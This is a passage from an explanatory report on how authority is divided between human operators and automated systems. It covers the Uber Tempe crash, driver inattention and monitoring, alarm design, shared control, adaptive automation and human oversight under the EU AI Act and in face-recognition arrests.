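| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then expected it to continue in the next lane | Looking down |
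| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown again, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. Without them, it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

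Uber suppressed braking because it reasonably feared false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But every measure against false alarms left the operator to handle more of the emergency.

The one-second suppression gave the system time to check its reading and the operator time to take control. Only the operator could brake during that second, but the system gave no alert when the suppression began, so an operator who was not already watching could not know that braking was up to them.

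After that second, the system would brake up to its limit of 7 metres per second squared only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, which in this crash left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond. If the brakes had instantly reached that limit 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit the woman at under 20 mph. The actual speed would have been higher, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber also restricted how quickly they could do so, but slower impacts kill far fewer pedestrians.

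Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow when the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 cases and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfectly working sensors, so the result is a best case.

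The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

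She had the authority to brake throughout, and probably would have been able to if she had been watching. Uber's design relied on her watching at one unpredictable moment after many uneventful trips, and the company had already cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep a record of an object's movements when reclassifying it, and to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking available.

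### Where drivers look

Drivers of ordinary partially automated cars also look away more, even if a test operator alone at night is an unusual case. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared manual driving with level 2. It measured the differences in standard deviations.

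| Measure | Difference at level 2 |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | No clear difference (0.04) |
| Looking away from the road | More (0.51) |
| Secondary tasks, all studies | More (0.28) |
| Secondary tasks, simulators | More (0.76) |
| Secondary tasks, real roads | No clear difference (0.11) |

The finding on glances is the most reliable. It held for glances at the instruments and elsewhere, and the researchers found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, as they did for workload and secondary tasks. The increase in secondary tasks also came mostly from three groups of people in simulators, who cannot be hurt if they stop watching.

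The workload results depended on the measure used. Reaction-time tests suggested that supervising was slightly more demanding than driving. Drivers themselves tended to rate manual driving as more demanding, and clearly did so when they had a secondary task in both modes. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around because supervising leaves them bored and under-occupied. This is plausible for some drivers, but it does not fit well with their own finding that average workload did not fall.

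Short studies of new users may also understate the problem. In one study that Vasta and Biondi include, drivers overall did no more secondary tasks at level 2, but those who had experience with such systems did. Another study followed ten drivers for four weeks. They handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the later part of the study.

Taking their hands off the wheel may worsen drivers' supervision of the car. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers in hands-off level 2 cars look less at the centre of the road and at the places where hazards are likely to appear.

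### Crashes with BlueCruise and Tesla systems

*NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) describes the NTSB's March 2026 report on two crashes in early 2024, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise switched on. In San Antonio, a Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another hit stationary vehicles and killed two people. Investigators found that the Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and using a phone, and that the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation system. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

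According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph at night. The San Antonio driver had received two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before the crash. BlueCruise did not detect the Honda in that crash and the automatic emergency braking did not respond to it, and the NTSB listed both failures as contributing factors. Even the American braking standard now facing delay would require a car at that speed only to brake, not to avoid the collision.

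Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and has consistently said that the system does not replace the driver's attention. Both statements can be true of a system that drives into a stopped car while working as designed. Two crashes also do not show whether BlueCruise makes driving more or less dangerous overall. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of similar drivers on similar roads, but Skores reports that federal rules do not require these systems to record crash data.

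In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also identified 211 frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid the obstacle or soften the impact. Designers can plan for inattention if it is foreseeable, even though the finding can also be used to blame drivers.

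A more recent crash raises the opposite problem, that a driver's override can cause harm. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. In July 2026 the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls the system Full Self-Driving rather than Autopilot and reports that NHTSA is also investigating. The finding establishes that the driver controlled the speed but not why the driver pressed the pedal, and a driver who means to brake can press the accelerator by mistake.

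### Does it help to monitor the driver?

Older driver-monitoring systems check whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly, and newer ones use a camera to follow the eyes and head. Drivers can fool both kinds, for example by putting a weight on the wheel, wearing sunglasses that hide their eyes, or holding a phone above the wheel so that they seem to be watching the road. Koopman wants the car to warn a driver who stops paying attention, then drive more cautiously, and finally stop somewhere safe if the driver still does not respond.

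Reminders change what drivers do. In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who drove Teslas for a month. The drivers learned to respond to reminders before they escalated, but they also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often between reminders. They had learned to meet the monitoring system's requirements, which takes less attention than supervising the car. The study had no group that drove without reminders, so it cannot show how much worse the drivers might have been without them.

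The NTSB found that driver monitoring in the BlueCruise crashes had missed glances away from the road. The two alerts in San Antonio show another limit, since a driver may look up long enough to end an alert without seeing what is ahead. Researchers still lack good evidence on whether monitoring reduces crashes, because getting it would require comparing large numbers of similar cars with and without monitoring.

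Another approach is to show drivers what the car has understood. *From Awareness to Intent* cites evidence from earlier experiments that projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improves takeovers after silent failures. A driver who sees the path run straight through a stopped lorry learns of the mistake before the car should have braked. But those experiments used fairly simple hazards, and the display helps only a driver who is looking through the windscreen.

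### Keeping the driver ready, or doing without

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024 in the countries that apply it, covers systems that the driver has to supervise. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away for more than about five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back at the road. If they ignore increasingly urgent warnings, the car must stop itself.

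A car at 120 km/h covers 167 metres in five seconds. In Tempe, the operator's last glance down lasted about five seconds, so a warning after five seconds would have come at about the moment she looked up. But 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. A system that warned her then, and locked her out if she kept looking down, might have changed how she behaved for the rest of the trip.

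UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems, which watch the road for the driver on motorways. When such a system reaches its limits, it has to ask the driver to take over, and it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds after asking. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate.

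The 10 seconds help only if the software detects that the driver needs to take over. A car that has mistaken a lorry for a sign will not request a takeover, so the regulation also makes the car responsible for responding to imminent collisions. It lets the system reduce or suppress driver input that would cause one. This divides authority more coherently than level 2 does, because the car that monitors the road must also respond to what appears there. Level 3 also requires much better perception, so carmakers have offered it only on certain roads and in certain conditions.

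Manufacturers have a reason to prefer level 2. Koopman points out that many American state laws regulate only levels 3 to 5, and that a system's level depends largely on whether its manufacturer declares that a human is supervising it. A company could put one remote supervisor in charge of ten cars, call the system level 2 and avoid those laws. The supervisor would be responsible for all ten cars but able to watch only one properly at a time.

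### Cars without a brake pedal

The remaining option is to have no driver. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to change the American brake standard, which dates from 1995 and requires a foot pedal for the main brakes. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the pedal requirement would apply only to cars with manual driving controls. A fully automated car could do without a pedal if its on-board systems controlled the brakes, but it could not rely solely on braking commands from outside the car.

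One argument for removing the pedal is that it serves no purpose in a car without a driver. Another is that it may be a hazard, since a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated driving. A passenger who has been reading is even less able to judge the traffic than an inattentive driver.

The cars would still have to meet the same stopping distances. The distance is measured from the moment the driver applies force to the pedal or, in a car without one, from the moment the software sends the command to brake. This tests the brakes equally well in both kinds of car, but the brakes worked in the Tempe crash, and the test does not check whether the software sends the command in time.

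Under the proposal, a passenger who sees the car making a mistake would have no direct way to stop it. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, so passengers could learn that the brakes were faulty without being able to do anything about it. This lack of control matters little in a split-second emergency, when even drivers perform badly. It matters more with slower problems, such as smoke in the cabin, a passenger who falls ill or a car heading towards a flooded road. People have time to judge these correctly, and the software may not recognise them at all.

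A pull-over button, which some robotaxis already have, would suit most of these cases better than a pedal. The passenger decides that the car should stop, and the software chooses a safe place. But if the software has failed, the button may not work, so a passenger would also need a way to cut the power without relying on the software.

Removing the driver also makes independent evidence about the software more important. On the same day, NHTSA withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme because it expected too few companies to take part. Companies would have reported on their automated cars and had them assessed independently, in return for possible exemptions from safety standards. The National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be mandatory.

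## What arrangements lie between advising and acting?

A driver at level 2 has full authority but may not be watching the road, and a passenger in a car without pedals has almost no authority. Designers have found several ways to divide authority more finely. An alarm can show how likely its warning is to be true. A machine can wait for the operator's consent, or act unless the operator objects. Operator and machine can push on the same controls, trade authority as the situation changes, or divide the cases between them. A second, simple machine can limit what the first one does.

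### Alarms graded by likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed alarms with more stages, such as yellow for a possible hazard and red for a probable one. The designer sets several thresholds on the same score, so that a red alert is more likely to be true than a yellow one.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four stages. Forty-four students acted as operators in a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. All three systems were equally sensitive and gave 68 alerts.

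| System | Alerts (share that were true) | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs | True alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 22 | 13 |
| Three stages | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 10 | 12 |
| Four stages | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 9 | 9 |

The last two columns are estimated from the others, because the students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. In the actual results, students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with each added stage. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and misses did not fall significantly. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, also concluded that people with graded alarms may respond less often overall but are better at picking out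 true alerts.

Graded alarms tend to fail at the lowest grade, which operators start to ignore. The students ignored 33 of the 34 yellow alerts, although about six of the 34 were true. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had treated the four stages as two. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, therefore added an on-off alarm with a high threshold to the comparison. People using this alarm missed fewer faults than with any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more. They probably took it more seriously because it gave fewer false alarms. Before adding colours, a designer should test whether an on-off alarm with a high threshold works as well.

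### Consent and veto

If the operator does not answer in time, a machine that needs consent does nothing, while a machine that allows a veto goes ahead. The choice between them should depend on whether a mistaken action or a mistaken failure to act would be worse. In the van example, ignoring an alarm was worse on average than braking, so an unanswered alarm should lead to braking. If the action were firing a weapon, most people would want the machine not to fire unless the operator approved.

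Consent works as a check only if the operator examines the proposal. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2001 with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who had to catch conflicts during simulated descents. The conflicts were either in controllers' instructions or in how the automation would carry them out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

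A veto has the same weakness, and the person must also use it before a deadline. Inagaki describes evidence for the veto from a computer simulation of a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The emergency procedure finished soonest on average when the automation acted unless vetoed, but operators' workload was lowest when the automation acted first and informed them afterwards. The operators were also simulated, so the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how reliable operators would be.

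### Sharing the controls

In haptic shared control, which David Abbink of Delft University of Technology has helped develop, the operator and the machine both apply force to the same steering wheel or stick. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering, and can give way or push back. Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Levels of Automation*, describe a version modelled on horse riding. A driver could tighten or loosen control of the car, much as a rider tightens the rein to control the horse closely or loosens it to leave more to the horse.

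A driver might start to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares three responses: a warning, a stiffer steering wheel that the driver can overpower, and a hard block that briefly ignores the driver's steering. The hard block prevents the collision if the computer detects both the lane change and the other car. The warning and the stiffer wheel prevent it only if the driver also gives up the manoeuvre.

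Suppose the computer makes each detection 95% of the time, and that 80% of drivers abandon the lane change when the wheel stiffens and 60% do when they get a warning. The hard block then prevents 90% of these collisions, the stiff wheel 72% and the warning 54%. If the computer detects a car that isn't there, the hard block prevents a safe lane change, while the stiff wheel only makes the driver push harder. A stiff wheel is also less of a nuisance than a buzzer when the computer wrongly predicts a lane change, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel may never feel it.

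In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a hard block on lane changes, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

Sharing the controls becomes dangerous when the operator and the machine work toward opposite goals. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the approach, then kept trying to land. Inagaki explains that the autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb, so the pilot pushed harder. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. Shared control therefore needs a rule for which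 side yields when the two keep opposing each other.

An operator and a machine can also split a task, as when a driver steers and adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. If another car cuts in, the driver may assume the system is now following that car and leave the braking to the system. Inagaki suggests that designers list every combination of the car the system is following and the car the driver thinks it is following, and work out how each mismatch could cause a crash. A display that marks the car being followed would reveal many of these mismatches, but only if the driver looks at it.

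### Authority that changes with the situation

Operator and machine can also take turns being in charge. The hardest question is whether the machine should ever take over without being asked. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it should, using the example of a driver who has not noticed that the car ahead is braking hard:

chance that automatic braking prevents the crash = chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting that the driver has not braked

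chance that a warning prevents it = the same product × chance that the driver then brakes in time

The last factor can't be more than 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. Waiting for more evidence would reduce false detections but leave drivers less time to respond to a warning, which strengthens the case for automatic action. These formulas leave out the harm of braking for a danger that isn't there, so they don't show that the machine should take over.

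Inagaki had included that harm in earlier work on rejected take-offs. When an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a decision speed called V1. Otherwise the pilot should continue, because too little runway may be left to stop. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, a burst tyre or bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the pilot may hesitate.

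The table gives a simplified version with illustrative costs. It assumes that 90% of alerts are true, that the computer stops the aircraft at every alert, and that the pilot recognises every false alert but sometimes hesitates over a true one.

| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless stop | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of hesitating when the engine has failed | 1 | 100 |
| Computer's expected loss per alert | 0.2 | 1 |
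| Chance of hesitating above which the computer should decide | 22% | 1.1% |

Far below V1, the pilot has room to hesitate because plenty of runway is left. Just below V1, an airliner covers about 70 metres a second, and even a small chance of hesitation outweighs the pilot's skill at recognising false alerts. In Inagaki's fuller model, too, the pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

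In the model, pilots could also keep authority throughout, but only if the cockpit display changed. An "Engine failure" message calls for stopping if it appears before V1 and continuing if it appears after, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

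Adaptive automation systems reallocate tasks as conditions change. The trigger can be an event, a drop in the operator's performance, or a sign of the operator's state, such as heart rate or pupil size. The Aegis defence system on warships, for example, has one mode in which an operator must press the fire button and another in which the system fires by itself because the operator may not have time to press the button.

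*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 experiments that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means adaptive automation had the better result.

| Outcome | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
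| Workload (less is better) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The benefits were largest when the operator's state triggered the switch and smallest when a drop in performance triggered it, which operators may experience as a reprimand. These results are weak evidence for letting a machine take over unasked, because Johnson combined systems that switch by themselves with systems that people switch. The paper also does not list all 35 studies, so readers cannot check the selection.

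### The problem of surprise

One objection to unrequested transfers is that they surprise operators, who may not know what the machine is doing or will do next. Even a mode the crew selected can surprise them. In an Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg that Inagaki describes, the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that descended at 3,300 feet a minute, which is about four times as steep at a typical approach speed. Flemisch and colleagues warn that users can keep track of only a limited number of modes, and each transfer of authority adds something to track.

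Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested voluntary and forced handoffs with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators handled several tasks at once on a simulator, while software estimated their workload to determine when to automate a task. They understood the situation better across handoffs and relied on the automation more appropriately when the handoffs were voluntary.

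The researchers also varied whether the display explained the automation's state and its reasons. They expected explanations to reduce workload, but found that the explanations increased it and made the situation harder to understand. Johnson, however, recommends always showing the reason for a transfer. Vogl and colleagues propose giving explanations on demand or in selected phases of flight, which would keep some of the benefit without adding workload at busy moments.

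Voluntary handoffs take time and attention, and an overloaded operator may have neither. Inagaki quotes William Rouse's argument that someone with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. He also cites experiments on automation that people had to start themselves. They benefited less from it when workload rose abruptly, and used it less when they were tired. The Army study tested handoffs based on workload, not one-second emergencies, so it gives little reason to require consent just below V1.

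Predictable transfers could reduce surprise in such emergencies. Pilots can learn that the computer takes charge above a certain speed and review that rule before each take-off, but they can't easily predict when software will classify them as overloaded. Transfers also should not be too frequent. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, a task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Researchers are still looking for workable arrangements. For air traffic control, Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues describe an adaptive digital assistant called CODA.

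### Passing doubtful cases to a person

In a deferral system, learned software decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold, and a person decides the rest. Suppose the software classifies 10,000 images. It is confident about 9,000 of them and gets 1% of those wrong. It is doubtful about the other 1,000 and gets 30% of those wrong. It makes 390 errors working alone. If a person takes the 1,000 doubtful images and gets 10% wrong, the total falls to 190.

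The person never sees the 90 images that the software got wrong with high confidence. A higher threshold would catch some of them, but the person would have to look at many more images. Raising the threshold also does little about unfamiliar objects, because a typical classifier divides 100% among the categories it has learned, and an object that belongs to none of them can still get a high score in one. If the training images included nobody carrying a large mirror, the software may classify such a person as empty floor with 99% confidence.

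Confidence alone is therefore a poor test for when to defer to a person. A system could also pass a case to a person when two different sensors disagree, and a person could check a random sample of the confident cases. In the example, a 2% sample would be 180 images and would normally contain about two errors. If new conditions raised the error rate to 10%, the sample would contain about 18 errors, an increase that a supervisor would notice.

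Deferral also makes sense only if the person is better than the software at the doubtful cases. Fog, for example, can make an image equally hard for both. There is little direct evidence from hospitals, because the researchers in the chest X-ray experiment calculated how well dividing cases this way would work but did not try it in a hospital.

### A simple monitor over a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding learned software with a run-time monitor, which steps in if the software is about to break a fixed rule. For example, the learned component can plan a robot's route while the monitor only calculates whether the robot could stop before the nearest obstacle, and applies the brakes if it could not. The monitor does not need to identify the obstacle, and engineers can test its rule far more thoroughly than they can test learned software.

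The F-16's ground-collision system, which only checks whether the aircraft can still clear the ground, is probably the best evidence for this approach, although it monitors a human pilot. Some monitors can work without sensing the outside world. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a terrain warning by climbing at full thrust, but left the speed brakes extended and hit a mountain. Inagaki suggests a mechanism that retracts the brakes when the pilot applies full thrust, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once.

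A monitor cannot catch an error that its rule does not cover, and it depends on its own sensors. It also needs a safe action to fall back on, such as stopping, which works for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight. If the rule is too cautious, the monitor interrupts normal work, and staff will look for ways to switch it off.

### A ship's lookout and a warehouse vehicle

A camera-and-radar lookout on a cargo ship and a person detector on a driverless warehouse vehicle both detect obstacles, but they can need very different arrangements. The numbers in both examples are illustrative.

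The ship's system detects another vessel 6 nautical miles ahead. If each is travelling at 15 knots towards the other, they will meet in 12 minutes. A needless turn counts as a loss of 50 units because it wastes fuel and may create a conflict with other traffic, while a collision counts as a loss of 10,000. One alert in five is true, and the officer on watch can check an alert at a loss of 1 unit. The officer wrongly dismisses 0.5% of true alerts and fails to answer 0.5% of all alerts, perhaps because the officer is asleep.

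| Response to an alert | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Turn at once | 40 |
| Turn only if the officer agrees | 21 |
| Turn if the officer agrees or does not answer | 11 |

The officer should decide while there is time, and the system should turn the ship only if nobody answers. The last row applies only if a later turn would still avoid the collision, so the deadline has to leave enough room to manoeuvre. The system could also sound an alarm in the captain's cabin before the deadline.

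Graded alerts suit the ship well, because the officer has time to check a yellow alert with binoculars or by radio. Deferral suits it too, but the camera's confidence alone should not determine which cases reach the officer. If the camera classifies a small boat as a wave with 98% confidence while the radar shows a steady echo, the officer should see both results. A simple monitor could sound an alarm whenever the radar predicts a close pass, whatever the camera's classification, but it would miss a wooden boat that reflects radar weakly. Forces on the steering control would achieve little, because the officer may not be holding it and the ship responds slowly.

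The warehouse vehicle is travelling at 1.5 metres per second when a worker steps out 1.2 metres ahead, so contact is 0.8 seconds away. If the vehicle slows at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.56 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to detect the worker and apply the brakes. A remote operator could not give consent, veto an action or decide a doubtful case in that time.

If hitting a worker is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 1 in 10,000. But needless stops add up. A vehicle that makes 100 an hour, each lasting ten seconds, loses more than a quarter of its working time. Grading the vehicle's actions can help, as it does with alarm colours, so that a weak detection slows the vehicle and a stronger one stops it. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

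A laser scanner could serve as the monitor and stop the vehicle for anything within its stopping distance, including a worker the camera had classified with high confidence as a box. But a scanner that sweeps a single plane at ankle height may miss someone leaning into the aisle from a ladder, so the vehicle still needs the camera.

Once the vehicle has stopped, a nearby worker or an operator with a camera view has time to decide whether it may start again. Waiting for their consent causes only a short delay. The vehicle can therefore have full authority to stop but need human consent to restart when it cannot confirm that the way is clear.

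## Where do law and policy require a human decision, and does the requirement work?

The warehouse vehicle's designer chose to make it wait for human consent, but in other cases the human's role is set by law. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of many AI systems, the European aviation regulator is drafting its own rules, and governments have argued at the United Nations since 2014 over whether a weapon may select its own targets. Most of these rules assume that a person with the authority to stop a machine will notice when to stop it.

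### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or remote face recognition, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

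The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. The right column applies each clause to hospital software that reads scans.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The radiologist knows that the software does badly on scans from an older machine |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The radiologist knows that a wrong grade can be persuasive |
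| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The radiologist knows whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of disease |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The radiologist enters a different diagnosis |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The radiologist switches the software off, and colleagues read the scans unaided |

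The last two clauses concern authority, and an inspector can check fairly easily whether a system has an override and a stop button. The first three concern ability, which is much harder to inspect. Clause (b) is the weakest because it covers only awareness of automation bias, and earlier research found that neither training nor instructions prevent that bias. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act puts this duty mainly on providers, although much of the bias comes from how the deployer organises the work.

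Clause (e) suits software that can stop without doing harm. A hiring system can halt at any moment and leave the applications unread, but an aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state. Similarly, an overseer can reverse a credit decision under clause (d) but not an emergency stop that has already thrown passengers to the floor.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remains free to organise its own resources. The AI Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may check in an hour. A regulator could argue that a radiologist with ten seconds per scan lacks the necessary support, but no court has yet ruled on what "necessary support" means.

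A company cannot escape these duties by adding a human reviewer. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. European data protection law, however, gives companies an incentive to add one, because its special safeguards for automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that most systems will therefore fall outside those safeguards, however little the human does. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

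### When the duties begin

None of the Article 14 duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists as in force. The general start date had been 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and face recognition will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

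The Omnibus will also bring AI in machinery under the EU's machinery regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the amendments. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. They would probably cover the warehouse vehicle. Cars and aircraft already have their own approval systems, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

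Providers also need to know what would count as compliance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, said in guidance from December 2025 that the relevant European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still under development. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that the hospital software has an override, but only an experiment could measure how often radiologists use it when the software is wrong.

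### Two people to check one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital in the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

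The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if double verification is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police who search recorded footage must still comply with Article 26, which forbids them from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the software's output.

Suppose police search a database of a million innocent people, and the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000, so it returns ten lookalikes. If an examiner wrongly confirms one lookalike in five, two false matches remain. A second examiner judging independently would reduce that to 0.4 on average. But if the second examiner looks at the same blurred picture and agrees with 80% of the first examiner's mistakes, 1.6 remain.

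An American case shows how human verification can fail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. The match report was labelled as only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. A detective had then put the photograph in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

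In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after facial recognition software produced a match and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition match and a witness's identification, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the witness had described.

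In all three cases a person confirmed the match. But the software had found the suspects because they resembled someone in a video, so the line-ups contained an unusually good lookalike. A witness who picks the lookalike adds little evidence beyond the software's match. The suspect's height, a visible pregnancy or phone records could have provided independent evidence.

In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people on the basis of a software match, with no other evidence linking them to the crime. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because many departments do not disclose when they use the software and nobody knows how many false matches officers correctly rejected. The cases still show that having a person confirm a match can satisfy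 a ban on relying "solely" on software without adding much protection.

Detroit accepted a more precise rule when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition match or a line-up that directly follows one. They must also have independent evidence. That requirement addresses the actual cause of these errors, whereas the AI Act's double check specifies only how many people must look at a match.

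### The classes of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the person using them. It set out the levels in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions |
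| 1, augmentation and assistance | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or making decisions |
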